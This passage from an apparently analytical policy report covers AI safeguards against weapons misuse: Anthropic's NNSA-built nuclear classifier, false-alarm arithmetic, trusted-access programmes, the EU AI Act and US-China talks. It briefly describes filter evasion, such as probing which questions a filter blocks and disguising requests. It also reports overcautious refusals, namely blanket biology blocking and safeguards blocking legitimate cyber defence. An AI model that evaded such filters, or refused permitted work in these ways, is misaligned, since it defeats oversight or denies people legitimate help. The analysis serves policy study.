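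The case for filtering biological answers is therefore reasonably strong, though it rests more on the rapid improvement of the models than on any demonstration that a novice with a chatbot can make a weapon. But a fair number of scientists think existing measures are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

### The nuclear classifier

A company that wants to block dangerous nuclear answers has to know which ones are dangerous, but Restricted Data law keeps much of that knowledge secret. Anthropic solved this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

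The officials wrote the list at a classification level low enough to share with the company. They could do this because knowing which questions are suspicious can be much less sensitive than knowing the answers. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, much as a spam filter sorts e-mail.

Testing the classifier raised a similar problem, because the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels. They repeated this several times to make the classifier more precise.

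In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 out of 300. The absence of false alarms among those 80 is encouraging, but by the usual statistical standard the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.7 per cent. People who want to build a weapon would try to disguise their questions, so the classifier would probably catch a smaller share of them than it did in the test.

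Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. It caught some deliberately suspicious prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know the classifier was running. It also flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons after events in the Middle East put these weapons in the news. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of current affairs.

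Critics have questioned whether anyone needs such a filter. Weapon material is harder to get than a design, and a filter on a model trained only on public documents mostly protects information that competent physicists can already find, as those in the Nth Country Experiment did. The best reply is that the filter is probably cheap and might slow down less capable people. It may also protect the company legally, since a model's new combination of public facts could be Restricted Data.

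The other objection concerns a private company's access to sensitive government knowledge. The NNSA chose what to share, which limits the risk of a leak. But outsiders cannot compare the classifier with the list it was based on, so only the NNSA, which helped build it, can check it properly. Users whose questions are wrongly flagged may never learn why. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but those companies would still need the NNSA's cooperation to copy it.

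A filter can also reveal information if users can see when it blocks them. Someone could submit many versions of a question, note which ones the filter blocks, and learn something about what officials consider sensitive, much as they could from a cleared official's comment on a leak. A classifier that only alerts the company's staff avoids this, but does not stop the user from receiving the answer.

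### Harmless users and dangerous ones

An accuracy of 96 per cent is a poor guide to how often a flag is right, because that depends mainly on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose that a million people each have one conversation about a nuclear topic, and that ten of them want help with a weapon. If the filter catches 94.8 per cent of dangerous conversations, as in Anthropic's test, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, it will flag nine or ten dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. That is about 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one.

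A filter flags *f*(1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*) harmless conversations for each dangerous one it catches, where *p* is the share of all conversations that are dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous conversations it catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations it flags. The table keeps *d* at 94.8 per cent and varies *p* and *f*.

| Dangerous conversations | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 3.7% false alarms |
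|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 11 | 39 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 105 | 1,055 | 3,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,055 | 10,500 | 39,000 |

All of these rates are assumptions except 3.7 per cent, which is the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the test. Outsiders have no good way to count dangerous requests, but the pattern would hold for any filter that looks for something very rare. In the example with ten dangerous people, the filter would be about 99 per cent accurate overall, while a filter that never flagged anybody would be 99.999 per cent accurate.

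Companies can reduce false alarms by checking in two stages. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a first classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. If the second classifier cleared 99 per cent of the harmless conversations in the example and kept 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, about 100 harmless conversations would remain, or about 11 for each of the nine dangerous ones. This assumes that the second classifier does not make the same mistakes as the first, which may be too optimistic if the company trained both on similar examples.

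The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A short delay while a second system checks the conversation barely affects the user, and a refusal is a nuisance. Closing an account or reporting its owner to the police is far more serious, and with numbers like these a company could not justify either based on a single flag.

### Biology filters and verified researchers

Anthropic accepted a very large number of false alarms when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The company considered the model able to give an attacker significant help, so it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. This let it release Fable 5 for other uses weeks or months sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules in August, and that blocked biology requests fell by about 85 per cent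 in its tests. The change allowed patients to ask about laboratory results and students to ask about basic biology.

Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic treats both models as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. Switching models therefore denies an attacker only Fable 5's extra ability, and the company still needs safeguards on Opus 5.

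Better filters can distinguish a student from an attacker fairly well, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a vaccine developer from an attacker, because both may ask the same question. The company then has to know who is asking. Under a trusted-access programme, researchers prove their identity and show that their work is legitimate, and the company relaxes some filters for them.

Anthropic was already exempting some users from its filters in 2025. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser restrictions on biology. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar approach for specialised biological software. It grades tools by risk, sets criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and gives guidance on checking users' identity. NTI says managed access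 also makes it easier to oversee how people use a tool.

This resembles the channel that nobody managed to build for the H5N1 papers in 2012, except that a company can later withdraw access to its model. A researcher who loses access keeps the answers already received but can't get more, whereas anyone who has read a paper already has its details.

The obvious weakness of trusted access is that a real scientist may also be dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", which a university address would not have revealed. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies add other oversight wherever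 they relax a model's restrictions. It also recommends that they publish false-alarm rates and report separately on each version of a model they offer, since a trusted customer and a member of the public may use the same model with different safeguards.

The programmes may also favour researchers at well-known institutions in rich countries, whose credentials are easiest for an American company to check. A virologist at a small public laboratory in a country where H5N1 circulates could have an equally good reason to ask. Developing countries have made a similar complaint about export licences, although an exporter refused a licence can at least appeal to a government.

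### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States in legally requiring companies to manage these risks. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required all developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document how they built them. The Act classes the most powerful of these models as posing "systemic risk", and a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

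The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which fills in the details of the EU's AI Act, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one of four dangers that signatories must always examine, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test whether a model would make weapons of these kinds easier to get or more destructive, and send a report to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Even for signatories, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

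The Act and the code regulate how a company deals with risk but let it decide which answers to block. Neither lists forbidden answers, which avoids the trouble that a published list of dangerous topics would cause. The drawback is that two companies can both comply while blocking quite different answers.

It is also unclear whether the rules cover specialised biological models. CMS's *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025) relays a warning that the European Commission's guidelines concentrate on models that generate language and other media. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) find the Act's wording ambiguous when applied to the protein model ESM3, but think its strictest duties should apply to such models. That would make sense, since these models could help an expert design something new.

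GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, is the fullest criticism of how the rules work in practice. It first objects that regulators cannot compare companies' results. A regulator could not use the figures from the studies described above to rank the models by danger, because Zhang and colleagues scored test answers against those of people using web search, Amazon had experts grade attack plans, and Reflection compared its model with a competitor's.

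GovAI also objects that companies mostly test the public versions of their models and pay less consistent attention to trusted-access versions, which may have weaker filters. It adds that regulators see little of how companies monitor and respond to new biological risks after release. It wants companies to test the trusted-access versions, report incidents, publish measures of how well safeguards resist attack, and present uplift results in a standard format. It also wants them to say in advance what they will do when a model crosses each danger threshold.

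These requests are sensible, and most would cost little compared with training a model. But detailed reports on how attackers defeat a safeguard would themselves be hazardous, so companies would probably have to give some of them to the AI Office in confidence. Some of the recommendations also depend on the Office issuing new guidance or revising the code.

The Office has hired outside help to monitor weapons risks from AI. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that it would develop biological tests as part of a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The group also includes GovAI and Nemesys Insights, a company whose staff helped design and write up Amazon's study. Few people know enough about both AI and weapons to do this work, so the EU will often have to rely on evaluators who also work with the companies it regulates.

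## Conditions for controlling AI outputs internationally

The EU requires developers to manage weapons risks, and the US government has shown that it can cut off foreigners' access to a model. But no international rule specifies which answers a company must refuse to give. The best available evidence on whether such a rule could work comes from the older controls and the first attempts with AI.

| Case | Instrument | Binding force | What it restricts | Who decides | How it held up |
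|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear secrecy | Classification | Law, for anyone under US jurisdiction | Weapon design and production of weapon material | Energy Department | Delayed others, but outsiders could work out a basic design by the 1960s |
| IAEA guidance | Advice to states | None | Details useful to a thief or saboteur | National authorities | Broad support, unknown effect |
| Supplier groups | Export licences | National law | Technology for listed goods | National licensing offices | Useful for goods, hard to judge for e-mail and speech |
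| H5N1 papers | Advice to journals; a Dutch export licence | None for the advice, law for the licence | Experimental methods | US advisory board; Dutch minister | Both papers in print by June 2012 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty with inspections | Law | Chemicals and purposes, not publications | Member states and the OPCW | Strong on listed chemicals, weak on knowledge |
| BWC and WHO guidance | Treaty; advice | Law for the treaty, none for the advice | Agents and purposes; research conduct | Governments, funders, editors | No inspections; journals disagreed about the same paper |
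| Biosecurity Data Levels | Restricted access | Proposed US law | New data on dangerous viruses | Proposed federal board | Apparently not adopted anywhere |
| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export licence | Law, for one company | All foreign use of two models | Commerce Secretary | Withdrawn after 18 days, legality unsettled |
| Company filters | Restricted access | Mostly voluntary | Individual answers | The company | Block many harmless questions; skilled users get past them |

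The table covers only nine cases. It probably makes secrecy look less effective than it is, because secrets that stayed secret do not appear in the public record.

### What seems to matter

Eight conditions seem to explain more about which controls worked than the strictness of the law alone. The Atomic Energy Act is very strict but did not keep the basics of bomb design secret, while the California botulism researchers kept a genetic sequence private for about a year without a secrecy law.

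The first condition is that the dangerous content can be defined. Nuclear weapon design is a fairly narrow subject, so officials can write guides to which information about it is dangerous. In dual-use biology, dangerous information is much harder to separate from the rest, and fixed lists miss new threats such as H7N9.

Restricting information also achieves little once it is public, which is why the government dropped its case against The Progressive. But combining public facts can take skill, as it did for Morland, and AI models are good at it. The value of restricting a model's output therefore depends on whether the person asking could have combined the facts without the model.

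Information is much easier to control when few people hold it. Only one laboratory had the botulinum sequence, whereas the horsepox team could submit its paper to several journals. Wasil and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI developers, arguing that even if 90 per cent are very careful, the least careful 10 per cent may be the most likely to release a powerful model.

Someone must also be able to identify the legitimate recipients, which was possible for Mythos 5 but not for the H5N1 papers. Finally, someone must be legally allowed to know the secret information and set the test, as the NNSA was for Anthropic's nuclear filter.

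Material controls can make up for leaks of information, as they have for nuclear weapons. They offered much weaker protection for the H5N1 methods, because many laboratories already owned the equipment.

The last two conditions are political. First, rival states need a shared interest in control. The United States and the Soviet Union could found the Nuclear Suppliers Group together during the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear powers. BWC members share an interest in preventing biological attacks but disagree about almost everything else. Second, legitimate scientists need a way to get the information. Otherwise, poorer countries may stop sharing virus samples, and researchers will try to get around the rules.

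### Three kinds of model

| Condition | Closed model reached online | Open-weight model | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dangerous content can be defined | By subject, less well by answer | The same, but only before release | Poorly, because the effect of a new sequence may be unknown |
| It is not already public | Facts often are, the combination may not be | The same, and the model is public too | New designs are not; much training data is |
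| Few actors hold it | Yes, a few companies | No | Depends on whether the developer publishes the tool |
| Recipients can be identified | Yes, at some cost | No | Yes, if users reach it online |
| Someone may lawfully know the secret and set the test | Yes for nuclear weapons in the US, less clear elsewhere | The same, but only before release | Few people are qualified |
| Material controls back it up | Well for nuclear weapons, poorly for biology | The same | Partly, through checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
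| The main states share the interest | Yes, as far as terrorists are concerned | Disputed | Partly |
| Legitimate science has a way in | Through trusted-access programmes | Yes, for everyone | Through managed access, where it exists |

A closed model meets most of the conditions because its developer sees every question and can change the filter overnight. The main exception is verifying users' identity. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June 2026, though a company that serves only vetted customers would find this much easier.

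Once a model's weights are published, no one can control who holds or receives them. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that running a capable model on a user's own computer removes any chance to detect misuse, enforce safeguards or check the user's purpose. Licence terms do not help much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this. It proposes that developers release a model openly only after showing that it is safe enough, with intermediate levels of access for other models. This would apply control before publication, the only point at which it can work, but it depends on tests that can predict what others will later train the model to do.

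A specialised biological design tool may produce a protein or DNA sequence whose function is unknown until a laboratory makes it. A filter can compare the sequence with known dangerous ones, but the most worrying designs would be new. Few people have a professional reason to use such a tool, however, so a developer could realistically vet them all. Most users also have to order the DNA from a company that makes it, and checking those orders may well do more good than filtering the tool's output.

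### One request across a border

Suppose someone in Brazil asks an American company's chatbot, running on servers in the United States, how to produce a nerve agent listed in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The user claims to be working on an antidote.

The company first filters the request under its own rules. If it blocks the request, probably nothing else happens, though it may close the account. No international rule requires the company to tell the Brazilian authorities, who might want to know about the request.

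If the filter fails and the model outputs usable instructions, several regimes apply at once. Nerve agents are on the US Munitions List, so under the Law Reform Institute's theory, the company has exported technical data without a licence. It could face a civil penalty even if the user tricked the model. The company might reply that the instructions were already in public libraries, and investigators would then have to search for them there. No court appears to have tested the theory.

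The Chemical Weapons Convention matters more for the user. Brazil has promised to make developing chemical weapons a crime, but work on protection against them is legal, so a prosecutor would have to prove the user's intent. The United States has promised to apply the ban on assistance to people and companies on its territory. But criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent, and a company that tried to block answers that help develop these weapons would have neither. Brazil could ask for an explanation under the Convention's consultation procedure, but only the company would have a record of the conversation.

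Resolution 1540 requires both governments to have suitable laws, but it provides no court where either could bring a complaint. If the company also sells the model in Europe, the EU's AI Office could ask how the company had assessed this risk, but it could not tell Brazil who was responsible for the model's answer.

Brazilian law therefore holds the user responsible for a purpose that is hard to prove, while US law may hold the company responsible for a transfer it did not notice. Different facts would change which laws apply. A request for a bomb design would bring in the Atomic Energy Act. If the company's servers were in Ireland, EU export rules might also apply. If an American asked a Chinese company's model the same question, US export controls would generally not apply, because the information would be coming from abroad.

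When a user downloads an open-weight model and asks it a question on their own computer, no controlled answer crosses a border. Export rules generally exempt published weights, so only the user would be answerable, and nobody else would know about the question.

### A list that would itself be dangerous

States could try to close these gaps by agreeing on a list of answers that no model may give, but the list itself would be hazardous. For developers to use it, it would have to specify in some detail what to block, including particular steps, combinations of facts and changes to a virus. An attacker who obtained it would be spared much of the work of finding out what is worth trying. The list would also have to go to dozens of companies and governments, some of which probably want such information for weapons of their own.

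Chemical weapons inspectors avoid this problem because their schedules only name substances. A list of forbidden answers would have to go one level deeper.

Governments could agree only on categories of hazardous information, such as "production of Schedule 1 chemicals". This should be fairly easy, because they already use similar ones. The EU's code of practice covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and China's AI safety framework names nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. But broad categories leave the difficult decisions to companies. A cautious company would block a toxicology student's questions, while a careless one would let through a production method that did not name the weapon.

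National agencies could test models in secret. Each agency would write its own questions, put them to the models of companies in its country, and publish only whether each model passed. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has worked with Anthropic in a way that shows this is possible for nuclear weapons. That arrangement would be difficult to extend to companies in other countries, since a Chinese company would be very unlikely to give the NNSA an unreleased model. An international body could not easily hold the nuclear questions either. If the questions revealed design information, a nuclear power that shared them with inspectors from other states could breach Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

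Other governments would therefore have to trust each agency's reported result. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI developers keep sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories, and an agency could do the same with its tests. It could prove years later which questions it had asked, and this record might discourage it from passing a favoured company too easily.

States could also share indicators of suspicious conversations. The NNSA gave Anthropic such indicators, and the OPCW's working group has proposed similar ones for chemistry. Indicators would be the easiest material for countries to share, though attackers would learn what to avoid if a list leaked.

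Public categories, secret national tests and confidential indicators would work best together. The United States already does something close to this with one company for nuclear weapons. For biology, governments would first have to decide who is qualified to write the test questions.

### What China and the United States agree on

An international arrangement to control AI outputs would achieve little without the United States and China, which develop most of the leading models. China's guidance suggests that it shares at least some of the concern about hazardous information. According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), China used the first version of the framework to tell developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training.

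China's most influential AI standards body published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a significant evolution because it covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and adds a scheme for grading risks. Its drafters warn that terrorists could use models to acquire weapons know-how, "undermining existing control regimes" (quoted in China Daily). They sensibly mention search tools connected to models as well as training data. The Chinese regulator said the framework would help advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms (statement reproduced in Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*).

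The framework is guidance, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese companies block. China also has a national standard on generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. China's 2023 regulations apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues note that these deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. China therefore has much experience restricting what models may answer, though largely for reasons unrelated to weapons.

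Talks between the US and Chinese governments have been slower. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 drifted into politics and trade, partly because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

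In May 2026, at a summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a planned protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The first dialogue took place in September. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed after a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that there was no formal AI agreement.

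Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Neither government has announced anything that deals with the answers a model gives to the public.

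Neither the Chinese nor the US government wants terrorists to get help making weapons from a chatbot. A similar fear of third parties led Cold War rivals to build the nuclear supplier regime. Chinese experts quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* favour cooperation on narrow problems. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests technical exchanges on safety testing and names biosecurity as a shared risk. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone.

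Open-weight models are the weak point of this shared interest. Almost all of China's models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to use the talks to press China to restrict them, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They add that the Trump administration also encourages open models. Their advice is good for keeping the talks going, but a terrorist who wanted to avoid filters would probably choose an open model, so the two governments would be leaving out the route that matters most for their stated aim.

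### Proposals and objections

The UN Security Council heard more ambitious plans on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need common testing standards, a system for reporting serious incidents, and ways to assess advanced models and verify each other's promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for common standards and fast reporting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio went further and called for governments to license the most advanced models.

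The proposed ban would add little by itself, because the BWC already prohibits biological weapons however they are designed. Common tests would be more useful, because they would let governments compare companies' results. Licensing would give a government the clearest power to stop a dangerous release. Amodei has also supported such a power at the national level. In an essay discussed in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), he proposes that states be able to block a model if independent testers find an unacceptable risk in areas including biological weapons.

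Pan and Cheng think that much of the legal basis already exists. They want states to confirm that Resolution 1540 covers the risk of AI helping non-state actors acquire weapons. This would be quicker than a new treaty and bind every UN member. But the resolution covers only listed technology, and its enforcement is already weak.

Their more original proposal is to treat the risk like pollution. Developers would pay a global tax that rose with a model's measured contribution to weapons risks, and could reduce it by building tools that help prevent proliferation. Responsible companies could also join a club that offers tax credits and easier access to chips. The tax would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards without anyone having to list forbidden answers. But it would require a reliable measure of a model's contribution, and it would be awkward to collect on a model that the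 developer gives away. Companies might also come to see the tax as the price of releasing something dangerous.

Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum in which developers and weapons experts would decide together which new AI abilities need limits. More than 100 people met in California in April 2026 to begin this work. The forum could combine developers' knowledge of the models with weapons experts' knowledge of secret information, but it would have no power over developers who stayed away. MacCarthy and Schonander want any international body to remain strictly non-regulatory and to share only test methods and safeguards. Their plan is probably the easiest for both governments to accept and the least likely to change what a reluctant company does.

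A problem for all these plans is that one company can withhold a model and another can then publish a similar one. Özcan and colleagues find no international consensus on when to release weights, and open models tend to catch up with closed ones within months. A limit on closed models would therefore keep an ability out of reach only for a short time, which governments could use to improve checks on DNA orders, for example.

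Free expression is a separate obstacle. American courts might treat an order to block certain answers as a prior restraint, and a treaty would not change this, because the Constitution takes precedence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dealt with the same difficulty by asking members to control technology only as far as their own laws permit. An agreement on AI would probably need a similar exception, which would make it weakest in the United States, where many of the leading companies are based. Governments might also use a weapons agreement as cover for political censorship. Public categories limited to a few weapons would make this easier to spot, which is another reason to prefer them to a secret list.

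Poorer countries have been promised peaceful exchange before. Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

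The complaint has some basis. Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to find software flaws grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Weber, a former Pentagon official quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calls for denying the most capable biology models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because he says those states are still developing biological weapons. If he is right about the weapons programmes, the case for refusing state laboratories is strong. But a rule based on nationality would also exclude Chinese vaccine researchers, and China would have no reason to join an arrangement that shut out its scientists.

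Excluded users may also switch to other models. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models to fight off a cyberattack in July, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue's company hosts open models and has an interest in promoting them, but a virologist blocked by a filter could also switch to an open model.

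Verification is weak too, though less so for public chatbots than for most weapons. An inspector needs permission to enter a chemical plant, but any government can open an account with a foreign chatbot and ask it questions. If the model answers a question that its developer had promised to block, the government has evidence within minutes. But the developer would see the questions, so a careful government would not use its most sensitive ones. The government also could not see the versions that a company gives to trusted customers or uses internally, or what a foreign military does with a model of its own. The IAEA could not fill this gap. Pan and Cheng point out that it has no mandate to monitor AI models and could not keep its guidance up to date with them.
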